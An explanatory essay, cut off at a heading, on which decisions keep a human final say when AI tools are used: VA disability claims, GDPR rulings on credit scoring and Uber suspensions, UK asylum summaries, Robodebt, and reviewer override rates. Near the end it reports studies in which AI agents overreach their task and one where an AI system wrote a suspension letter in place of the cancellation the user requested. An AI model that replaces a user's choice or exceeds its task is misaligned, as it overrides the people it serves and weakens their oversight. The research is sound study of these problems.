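# AI Assistance and Human Authority: Which Decisions Should Keep a Human Final Say

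## What does it mean to have the final say over a decision?

The final say over a decision is the power to settle it. When an AI system is involved, that power includes the practical ability to reject what the system proposes. Organisations now use AI systems to summarise files, flag cases, score people and recommend actions. Such output is decision support if a person weighs it and then decides. Some systems settle cases themselves. The difference matters most for consequential decisions, those that seriously affect someone's life, such as their health, liberty, income, housing or close relationships. Philosophers, lawmakers and, in late 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies have argued over which of these decisions a person should still make.

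Officials often assure people that a human makes the final decision. That assurance does not specify what the person did before deciding, what alternatives they had, or whether they knew enough to choose one.

### One application, four stages

Researchers who study how people work with machines used to rank automation on a single scale, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation, so a machine might do nearly all of the gathering and none of the selecting. The scheme is better for describing who does what in an office than for predicting how well the office will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning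 agree with a critic that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

One example is a veteran's claim for disability compensation from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The programme paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by the chief scientist of Congress's audit office. VA gives each successful applicant a percentage rating that represents the average loss of earning capacity from the injury or illness, and the payment depends on this rating. Without automation, an examiner requests the service and medical records, reads them, chooses a rating and authorises the money.

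Gathering evidence is the obvious step to automate first, because claims get stuck there. In July 2026, 80% of VA's 600,000 pending claims were in the evidence-gathering phase, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The Social Security Administration, which runs a separate disability programme, can gather records much faster. Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, quotes an official who says it takes seconds or minutes to obtain a claimant's complete records. This is done through a data-sharing network and need not involve AI. If the machine does no more than gather records, the examiner still reads the file and judges it.

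At VA, a tool named Automated Decision Support also does part of the analysis. It uses machine learning to retrieve evidence, then shows the examiner which requirements for a benefit the file meets. For a Navy veteran, it checks the dates of service and whether the veteran came within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. A VA official gave this example in testimony reported in Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), and added that the tool "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim".

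That is fair as a statement about selection, but an examiner who works from a summary sees only what the summary contains. VA's inspector general found in 2023 that the tool missed relevant information and picked out false evidence, and that wrong decisions on claims followed, according to The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military. VA has since changed the tool, and the inspector general has accepted the changes. Public figures don't show whether it now helps or hurts accuracy. VA told Congress in April 2026 that examiners got over 94% of individual medical issues right, the best rate in two years, while a critic on the committee pointed out that only 83% of whole claims were free of error. Both numbers cover all of VA's claims work, including work by the roughly 10,000 examiners who joined between 2021 and 2024, so neither isolates the effect of the software.

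With selection, the machine would name the rating. In December 2025, VA's inventory of AI projects listed Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would have proposed a rating for an examiner to review and approve. VA later told The War Horse that it had paused the project indefinitely. However, Thomas notes that VA expects generative AI to be capable of "preliminary adjudication", among other tasks.

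VA has already automated all four stages at once, in a related programme and with simpler software. The programme, Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, is a benefit for survivors of veterans who die of causes connected to military service. After one veteran died of heart disease in 2023, an automated system wrongly approved $22,692 for the family in two days. It had linked the death to military service without checking for the required medical evidence, according to WHQR (2026), a North Carolina radio station. The case comes from the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). Auditors counted at least $2.7 million in incorrect payments over about a year, according to Task & Purpose. Thomas adds that almost all of the automated decisions and letters had legal or procedural problems.

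This software followed rules that people had fixed in advance, so it is a poor example of what current AI can or cannot judge. But an AI system would step into the same arrangement, in which records lead to payments without an examiner checking them. The VA Office of Inspector General recommended that automated decisions get the same scrutiny in quality reviews as ordinary ones, and closed the recommendation as implemented in July 2026.

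According to FedScoop, a VA technology official told a House subcommittee that same month that every disability claim is "decided by a trained VA employee, not by AI or automation". The death claims do not strictly contradict this, since a survivor's claim is not a disability claim. But anyone who took the statement to cover VA benefits in general would have been wrong about 2023 and 2024.

### Choosing, and being entitled to choose

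The stage at which a machine begins to decide depends on what "decide" means. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished two senses. In the narrow sense, to decide is only to select a course of action, as when someone picks any card in a card trick. In the broad sense, deciding also includes investigating the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and choosing on that basis.

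In the narrow sense, the examiner who reads the summary and enters a rating makes the entire decision. In the broad sense, the examiner and the software share it, and the software's share may be large. Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse that about 86% of the time a claim was pending was spent on the evidence and the work around it, and that making the decision was one of the quickest parts. But time is a crude measure of influence, because a choice that takes ten minutes can involve all the discretion in a case.

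People also make the opposite mistake and credit a machine with a decision they made themselves. Moor imagined a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of the staff have the least seniority. Managers chose both the size of the cut and the seniority rule.

Moor thought a computer could decide in the broad sense, not just select as a tossed coin does. His evidence was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel that looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted formula, and adjusted the weights as it played more games, until it beat a champion. He answered the objection that deciding requires consciousness by saying that people often choose their clothes, or steer through heavy traffic, without noticing that they are deciding.

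A more persistent objection is that only people decide, and computers are just tools they use to do it. Moor, who would forbid computers only the choice of our basic goals and values, argues that this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Ability is competence, while power requires the right position and the authority that goes with it. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. The public uses the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Similarly, when an agency uses software to decide claims, the software can still be what decides them.

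Confusing the ability to decide well with the authority to decide leads to some bad arguments. MYCIN, a 1970s program, recommended drugs for bacterial infections, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. That was evidence of its ability, but physicians who consulted MYCIN kept the power to prescribe, and a better score would not by itself have been a reason to take that power from them. Similarly, an agency's refusal to hand over power to software does not show that the software is incompetent.

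### Formal and real authority

Someone can also have the right to decide without controlling what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board, and top executives often approve their divisions' projects without examining them.

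Their model shows why a sensible person would do that. A superior holds formal authority, and a subordinate proposes projects. The superior finds out what the possible projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, worth B. If she is uninformed and the subordinate makes a proposal, she accepts it, because a project picked blind could be much worse. On average she then gets a fraction α of B, where α measures how well the subordinate's preferences match hers. Her expected payoff is

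E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of informing herself.

Suppose, for illustration, that E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8. The superior decides on her own knowledge in 20% of cases. She approves the subordinate's proposal unexamined in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to act. Before costs, she gets 0.776B, compared with 0.2B if she refused every proposal she could not check. She therefore approves the proposals she cannot check, and the subordinate has real authority in 72% of cases without having the right to decide.

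Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that move real authority downwards, and VA examiners work under both. The War Horse reports that the agency raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month in 2025. In July 2026, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee complained of cuts to 2,700 claims examiners since the start of 2025. Less time per claim lowers E.

The comparison between a subordinate and software has limits. The subordinate in the model has private aims, such as an easier job or a better career, that pull his proposals away from what the superior would want. A rating tool has no such aims, but its proposals can still differ from what a fully informed examiner would choose, because it misses evidence or because someone gave it a bad target, and α can represent that difference too. The information gap works the same way in both cases, since a person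 who has not read the file depends on the subordinate or tool that has.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) treat human approval in research teams that include AI systems as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it up to someone else. Having the final say requires the knowledge, time and standing to say no, as well as formal authority.

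### Four arrangements that share a name

Zheng and colleagues point out that authority applies to particular actions. One participant may be allowed to propose an action and another to approve or stop it, and a critic who spots a flaw may have no right to halt the work. "The human has the final say" can therefore describe at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who selects the option | What happens if the person does nothing |
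|---|---|---|
| The person decides after advice | The person | No decision |
| The person must approve | The AI system, subject to a signature | The proposal waits |
| The person may veto | The AI system | The option takes effect |
| The person hears an appeal afterwards | The AI system | The option stays in effect |

With Automated Decision Support, the examiner decides after receiving advice, because the summary sheet contains no rating and the examiner has to work one out. Smart Ratings Recommendation would have had the examiner approve a rating instead. An examiner shown a proposed 50% would only have needed to look for a reason to depart from it.

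When a human has only a veto, a decision takes effect unless they act. Suppose software set the rating on a benefits claim and payments began after ten days unless an examiner stepped in. If the examiner was ill or behind on other files, the claim would go through, whereas a rule requiring their approval would have held it up. That may be worthwhile when the software grants benefits, since the applicant gets the money sooner, but it is much harder to defend when the software denies a claim.

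Appeals are valuable because they make decisions contestable, meaning the person affected can challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, but they place the burden on the applicant. John Cordle, a Navy veteran, filed a claim for sleep apnea in 2022 and received three denials before the Board of Veterans' Appeals approved it, about three years after he filed. His rating went from 40% to 80% and his payment rose by $1,400 a month, according to The War Horse. Nothing in that account suggests that software caused the denials. Other applicants also face long waits. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* reports that the number of pending disability hearings at Social Security, the appeal stage for people whose claims failed, rose from about 281,000 to 358,000 in a year.

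Human review means examination by a person who can change the result. It can happen before or after a decision takes effect, and an agency can use both. An appeal on its own reaches only people who ask for it, and most people never do. A VA official put the appeal rate at around 11%. If software made the first decision, that rate held and appeal were the only safeguard, no person would examine roughly nine in ten cases.

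### Consequential decisions and AI agents

Not every choice a machine makes needs such safeguards. One of the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 holds that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene explains what that would mean in practice with the example of a walking robot, whose operator is comfortable letting the machine choose where each foot lands. A decision is consequential because of its effect on somebody's life, and technical difficulty is a poor guide to that effect. Walking is hard to engineer, but a single footstep rarely matters to anyone. The software that approved survivors' benefits ran on fixed rules, yet a family's income depended on the result.

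The question has become practical because of AI agents, systems that produce text but can also act, for example by sending messages, spending money or changing files. By late 2026, such systems can write and debug code, operate tools and carry a research project through several stages, in some cases stopping at set checkpoints where a person decides whether they continue, as Zheng and colleagues describe. Automating the last stage of a decision used to require software written for that one task. An agent can carry out many kinds of task, so whoever uses one has to decide which actions need a person's approval.

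Greene raised the difficulty with this in 2017, asking "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employee told to "go figure it out" understands, without being told, that this does not allow breaking the law or spending all of the company's money on one small problem. Someone who gives an AI agent the same instruction relies on the same unstated limits.

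## When does a recommendation, a summary or an alert become a decision?

An AI agent that pays a bill has clearly acted. Many AI systems only produce a ranking, a summary or a warning, and an official then signs the letter refusing someone a loan or refuge. Arguments about who decided in these cases usually rest on one of three tests, though people seldom say which one they are using.

### Three tests for who decided

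Under the formal test, the decision belongs to whoever signs it. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, defends its AI tools for asylum casework this way. A spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). This test is easy to apply, and it gives the person affected someone to appeal against. But a signature looks the same whether or not the signer read the file, and Aghion and Tirole's model explains why a sensible superior will often approve proposals unread. The test also doesn't help when nobody signs, as with a consumer's credit score, which no official approves before a bank uses it.

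Under the counterfactual test, an AI output decided the case if the outcome would have been different without it. The test detects influence that a signature hides, but it also includes cases that a person decided. If a data-sharing network turns up a hospital record that an examiner would have missed, the rating may change, but the examiner still made the decision by reading and judging the record. The test also misses cases that no person considered. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 100 claims, an official signs all 100 refusals unread, and a careful official working alone would have refused 90 of them. The test counts only the ten claims whose outcome the tool changed. The other 90 applicants got the right answer, but no person considered their claims.

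Evidence is also a problem, because nobody can observe what the same official would have decided on the same file without the tool. A developer of AI tools for government who writes as benjosaur points out in *Does the human still make the decision?* that two officials may reach different conclusions from one file anyway, so a different result in a single case proves little. It is better to compare the spread of outcomes with and without the tool. That can show how the tool affects an office's decisions overall, but not whether a machine refused a particular applicant.

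Under the practical test, the person made the decision if they could have departed from the output and people in their position sometimes do. Of the three tests, this is the closest to what having the final say requires. Both conditions are necessary because an official who is allowed to disagree but has agreed a thousand times in a row may have stopped checking the output.

Override counts are hard to interpret. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches every error, she overrides it 1% of the time. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches one error in five, he overrides it 2% of the time but lets through wrong results in 8% of cases. An override count therefore means little without a separate estimate of how often the tool is wrong, which experimenters can get by planting errors.

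### The word "solely" in European law

European courts have had to choose among these tests when applying Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice read the right as a general prohibition, so it protects even people who never invoke it.

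Under the wording that the court applied, the prohibition has exceptions: an organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the organisation must give the person safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

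In their guidelines, European data protection authorities rejected a formal reading of "solely" that would let an organisation escape all of this by having an employee click "approve" at the end. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a Dutch case note, reports that under the guidelines the human's part must be more than symbolic, and someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must perform it. This is only half of the practical test, because it doesn't cover whether reviewers ever change a decision.

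### Two reviewers and a symbolic act

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in April 2023, in a case four drivers brought against the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud. According to Uber, as reported in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, two members of its risk team then took the final step, and internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's findings. Uber closed the four drivers' accounts for fraud and told them the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had done.

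A lower court had found nothing wrong with this. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, Uber told the court that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. The judges accepted this procedure, which looks thorough on paper, as "meaningful human intervention".

The appeal court wanted evidence that the arrangement worked, but Uber had not explained how its reviewers affected the result. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barrister Turner (2023). WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team, based in Kraków, contacted a driver after the first warning and resolved the matter through that conversation. On this point, the court found for three of the drivers. The fourth lost because Uber had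 interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the judges thought made real human involvement plausible.

Interviewing a driver does not necessarily change the outcome, and the driver whom Uber interviewed lost the account like the rest. But an interview does bring in information that the software did not have. A reviewer who sees only a fraud flag and the data that produced it can do little except agree. A company could make interviews a mere formality, just as it can with signatures. Still, the court was right to expect Uber to prove its case, since a driver cannot show what two reviewers in another country did or did not read.

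In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser separate two questions that the Uber case combines: whether a human appears to be involved in a decision, and whether one actually is. On the appeal court's findings, Uber's process appeared to include human judgement but in substance did not. The reverse happens when a company sells a service as automatic but has staff perform it by hand. Appearances matter to the person affected even if the outcome is the same. A driver told that specialists investigated him has less reason to object than one told that a rule was triggered.

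### A credit score as a decision

The human reviewers in the Uber case worked for the company that ran the software. In the CJEU's case, as often happens, one organisation ran the software and another signed the decision. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that predict consumers' behaviour, such as whether they will repay a loan. It scores a person by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has done.

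A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also used the formal test as a defence, saying that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

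The judges divided Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, and refusing credit is clearly a decision under Article 22. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that it was less clear whether a score could be one. The CJEU relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The judges held that calculating a score is itself a decision when the score plays such a determining role.

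The judges held that the decision was made one step before the bank, when the agency produced the score. No human reviewed anything there, so the decision was "solely" automated, and the judges did not examine whether the bank's staff reviewed applications properly. Their main reason was that SCHUFA's view would have left a gap. If the score were only preparation for a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and she could not get one from the bank either, because a bank generally does not know how the score works.

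The court's phrase, that the lender "draws strongly" on the score, amounts to a test of whether the lender would have decided differently without the score, applied to a pattern of cases. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bank that ignored the score, examined each application and found the same unpaid debts would also refuse almost everyone with a low score. Showing that low scores produce the refusals takes some knowledge of the bank's routine. The judges also set no threshold, so a bank that refuses 70% of low scorers can argue that it falls outside the ruling. Lawmakers in the EU and Colorado have since tried to define how much influence is enough.

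The finding concerned only low scores. When a score is good, the bank may still consider other things, such as income or the size of the loan. The score could then determine refusals but be only one factor in approvals.

Under the ruling, the GDPR prohibits the kind of scoring OQ faced unless an exception applies and the safeguards are in place. Six months earlier, Metikoš had criticised the Amsterdam judges for limiting the right to an explanation to wholly automated decisions, since an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person takes. The CJEU's ruling partly answers that criticism, but only where the decision relies strongly on the algorithm's output. Weaker reliance may be common. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) studied automated systems in migration, asylum and mobility. Palmiotto argues that the legal categories fail to capture systems that assist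 officials without replacing them, and offers a taxonomy of automated decisions for analysing which fundamental rights are at stake.

### Recommendations: defaults and rankings

A recommendation is the closest of the three to a decision because it already names an outcome. Three English councils are testing an AI prototype for householder planning applications, such as loft conversions. It sorts the applications, summarises the key information and gives the planning officer an initial assessment, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system*. The prototype is meant to cut the average time from eight weeks to four. A qualified officer is to review and approve every assessment before any decision.

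That satisfies the formal test. The practical test depends on where the four-week saving comes from. If the tool mostly shortens queues and paperwork, officers may judge applications as carefully as before. But if officers check the tool's assessment instead of making their own, its answer has become the default, meaning the result that stands unless somebody objects. Defaults are powerful because an officer who disagrees has to work out an alternative and defend it, which takes more effort than approving. A council could reduce this difference in effort by having officers record their own view before they see the tool's assessment.

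Whether people follow a recommendation seems to matter more than how it is worded. benjosaur imagines a calendar entry about a friend's birthday, then the same entry with the line "You should message her" added. The second version feels as if the calendar has taken over. Yet apps already attach such instructions to their notifications, and most people have learned to ignore them. A bare number, with no instruction attached, can determine much of what happens if everyone acts on it.

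A ranking can be advice about the people near the top and a decision about everyone else, even if nobody recommends rejecting anyone. Suppose software ranks 300 job applications, and a recruiter reads only the top 30 and interviews six. She chose those six, but she made no choice about the 270 people whose applications she never opened, although she could have scrolled down to them, so the ranking rejected them. For those 270, this looks very much like the recruitment without human intervention that the GDPR's preamble mentions.

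Without the software, the recruiter would probably not have read all 300 applications either. She might have read only the first 30 to arrive, which is a worse way to choose. That is a fair argument for using the ranking, but it does not mean that she turned down the other 270.

### Summaries: the asylum interview

Officials find it easy to classify a summary as help, since it proposes no outcome. The UK's asylum system is a hard test of that view because so much depends on a single document. Home Office caseworkers may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to condense it into a short document.

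The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not; in the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. Across both pilots, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. The caseworkers recorded these times themselves.

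Technical specialists checked every summary before any caseworker used it. They withdrew 9% because of errors or missing information, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. Quality assessors later sampled decisions from both groups and found similar proportions sound. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. But caseworkers in the pilot saw only summaries that specialists had passed, so the result doesn't show what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty one.

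The evaluators interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they leaned on the summaries. None thought the summary had influenced their decisions, and the evaluators added that it had no potential to do so, "as it does not replace any stage in the process". This reasoning applies the formal test, but influence depends on whether the decisions would have been different without the summary. A summary can leave every stage in place and still change what the caseworker knows at each one. Caseworkers are also not well placed to notice this. If a claimant described a threat from a gang and, thirty pages later, her political activity, but the summary covers only the gang, a caseworker who relies on it won't feel influenced. Comparing outcomes between the two groups gives better evidence. It showed no significant difference for the most common nationality, and the pilot was too small to test much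 else.

Caseworkers must have done something differently to save the 23 minutes. Some said the summary refreshed their memory of a case, which is fairly harmless, but others may have read less of the transcript. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for the passage behind it. Some interviewees said this used up most of the time saved. Only 42% of survey respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, and 23% of users were not fully confident in it. The survey had 26 usable responses, so that 23% is probably six people. A companion tool, which searches policy notes on claimants' home countries, was designed more cautiously, since its users have to open the full note before they can rely on it.

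All asylum caseworkers have had the summary tool since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions. Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, whereas specialists checked every summary in the pilot. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the Home Office failed 45 of 203 summaries it checked, or 22%. The department has not published its marking form, and it might fail summaries that the pilot's specialists would have passed. Even so, the live failure rate does not support the idea that the pilot had already found the worst of the tool's problems.

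Caseworkers can still depart from a summary by reading the transcript, but nobody would see them do it. A caseworker who rejects a proposed rating leaves a record of the disagreement, whereas one who spots an omission in a summary just writes a better decision. Override counts are unreliable for recommendations and hardly exist for summaries.

That leaves the claimant as the obvious person to catch a mistake. Illingworth notes that she can correct the record of her interview but not the summary, which she never sees. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell claimants that it uses AI to summarise their cases. A legal opinion that the group commissioned, as reported by the immigration law site EIN, stresses that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". On that view, a summary is more like new evidence than an index, and a claimant would normally expect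 a chance to answer evidence about herself.

### Alerts: who has to prove what

An alert looks less like a decision than a recommendation or a summary does, because it only marks a case for attention. Its effect depends on what happens to the person concerned before someone checks the alert.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions between 2018 and 2022. Uber had blocked the accounts of drivers its systems flagged for suspected fraud, such as apparently taking needless detours to raise the fare, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention".

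Uber is appealing, and says that such suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed these accounts permanently without human review. Even if both points are true, software may still have made a consequential decision, because a driver whose account is blocked earns nothing through Uber until somebody unblocks it. A later review can shorten that loss but cannot prevent it. Uber would otherwise have needed a reason to stop a driver working, but after the flag the driver needed a reason to be let back in, such as roadworks that explained the detour.

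Australia's Robodebt scheme did the same to people on welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019, with much simpler software. A program compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people had declared to Centrelink, the benefits agency. When the figures did not match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, in some cases for wages from years before. If the person did not reply or could not produce the payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

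Averaging annual income gives wrong fortnightly figures for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight of the year. The system therefore treats $1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and calculates a debt.

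The mismatch was reasonable as an alert, because the two sets of figures might differ for a bad reason and were worth checking. Officials once did that checking and could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt left it to recipients and treated silence as a failure to disprove the debt. The government conceded in the Federal Court in 2019 that it had no valid basis for a debt that rested on averaging, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

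In a case like Robodebt, identifying the official who signed may not explain how the decision was made. An agency that says a person owes it money ordinarily has to prove it. Robodebt's flag shifted that burden to the recipient, so the outcome depended on whether they had kept old payslips. An official who looked at the file later would have found a calculated debt and no evidence against it. An alert remains decision support only if nothing happens to the person until somebody has looked into it, and if the person's silence is not treated as proof.

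When staff look only at the cases a system flags, the system also determines which cases nobody examines. The people a fraud check passes over mostly benefit, but patients or children in danger may be harmed if a system meant to identify them misses them.

### Does the last step settle it?

The official assurances in these cases all refer to the last step, and there are some good reasons for that. Only the final act changes a person's legal position, and whoever performs it can usually refuse or send the file back. Decision-makers have also always relied on earlier work by others. Ministers choose among options that civil servants have drafted, and judges decide on evidence that lawyers have selected, yet people still say that the minister and the judge decided.

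The weakness in this defence is that earlier steps determine how much is left to decide. benjosaur gives the example of public consultations, in which a government asks people about a proposal and may receive a very large number of replies. Officials want AI to sort the replies into themes. This requires judging which themes matter, and there may be several defensible answers, each of which loses some information. Ministers then use the themes to choose a policy. If a concern was left out of the themes, ministers never saw it and so did not reject it.

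Human staff leave things out as well, so the comparison with civil servants is fair up to a point. But fifty officials reading consultation replies will have different habits, and one may pick up what another overlooks, whereas a single tool with a consistent tendency will apply it to every reply. A minister can also ask an official what they left out and why. An AI system will generate an answer to the same question, but someone has to check that answer against the replies. The CJEU rejected the defence in the credit case, where it would not treat the score as a "preparatory act" and the bank's refusal as the only decision.

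The person taking the last step does make the decision when they can reopen the earlier steps. Immigration judges in the UK may now use an AI chatbot to list the disputed issues and fill in a decision template from that list, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. They must not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their judgments. The list largely determines what a judgment will discuss, but a tribunal hears from both sides, so a barrister who notices that the judge has overlooked an issue can raise it at the hearing. The asylum caseworker can go back to the transcript, but no one else is in the room to point out that the summary has left something out.

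## Do people who hold the final say use it?

An asylum caseworker is free to open the transcript, and a benefits examiner is free to reject a proposed rating. An organisation can cite its override rate, the share of AI recommendations that its staff reject, as evidence that they use this freedom. But even when two reviewers check the same tool's output and have the same override rate, the quality of their work can be very different.

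### Twenty overrides each

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing 200 benefit applications, but 30 of the applicants qualify. Anna and Tom each review all 200 files and override the system 20 times. Anna corrects 3 of the 30 mistakes, and Tom corrects 18.

| | No reviewer | Anna | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals caught | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 0 | 17 | 2 |
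| Wrong refusals that stand | 30 | 27 | 12 |
| Wrong decisions in all | 30 | 44 | 14 |

Tom and Anna both override 10% of the refusals. Tom cuts the number of wrong decisions by more than half, while Anna raises it from 30 to 44. She does no better than chance, because she corrects three wrong refusals and 20 files picked at random would contain three on average, given that 15% of the refusals were wrong. Her reviews might still be worth having, but a wrong refusal would have to be nearly six times as bad as a wrong payment, since she approves 17 people who don't qualify and only 3 who do.

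To tell Anna and Tom apart, the office needs to know what share of the errors each catches (10% for Anna, 60% for Tom) and what share of each reviewer's overrides are justified (15% for Anna, 90% for Tom). Calculating these shares requires knowing which refusals were wrong, and in ordinary casework nobody knows that when the reviewer signs. Researchers can plant errors or look for cases in which it later became clear whether the refusal was right.

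Researchers look for two kinds of failure. Rubber-stamping means approving an AI system's output without examining it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag. It can affect even people who examine the output with some care.

### Approving what an AI agent asks to do

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like an override rate, this number is ambiguous, because if 97% of the requests are harmless, a user who reviews them perfectly would also approve 97%.

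Anthropic therefore planted an error in a coding study of 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests, so habit seems to explain part of the failure.

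Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. The exact figure may therefore not apply to programmers at work. These are weaker reasons to doubt the general finding, since the testers knew somebody was evaluating them and still approved the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding their review would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

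The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. A plan usually comes once, at the start of a piece of work, and concerns what the user wants done. Permission requests can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work. People do use their final say on the question they care about, which suggests that they would give better answers if they were asked less often. Many users have already reduced the number of permission requests themselves, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

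People are better at refusing bad requests when those requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve actions as they came up each saw seven that went beyond the agent's task. They approved 96 of 238, or 40%, and refused a far larger share than Anthropic's testers did. Seeing several such actions may make a person suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command among many ordinary ones. Real use is probably closer to Anthropic's test.

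In the experiment's initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one. Only 16 people were in the policy group, and the plausible range for the gap is 10 to 40 points.

People who examine an agent's work also miss defects, so rubber-stamping cannot be the whole explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. A manager would therefore not have discovered the missed defects by checking whether these reviewers had opened the files and run the tests, or by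 asking how sure they were.

An agent can even replace a person's decision without the person objecting. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), participants used an AI system to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the system instead wrote a letter that suspended the arrangement. Forty-five sent the suspension letter, seven sent a real cancellation and eight sent nothing. Some of the 45 may have decided that a suspension would do, but about as many people sent a letter as in the group whose AI system complied, so the switch deterred few people from sending one. Open resistance had a larger effect. When the system argued with the request, between 47% and 60% of people sent a letter, compared with 88% when it complied.

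### Recommendations that favour one group

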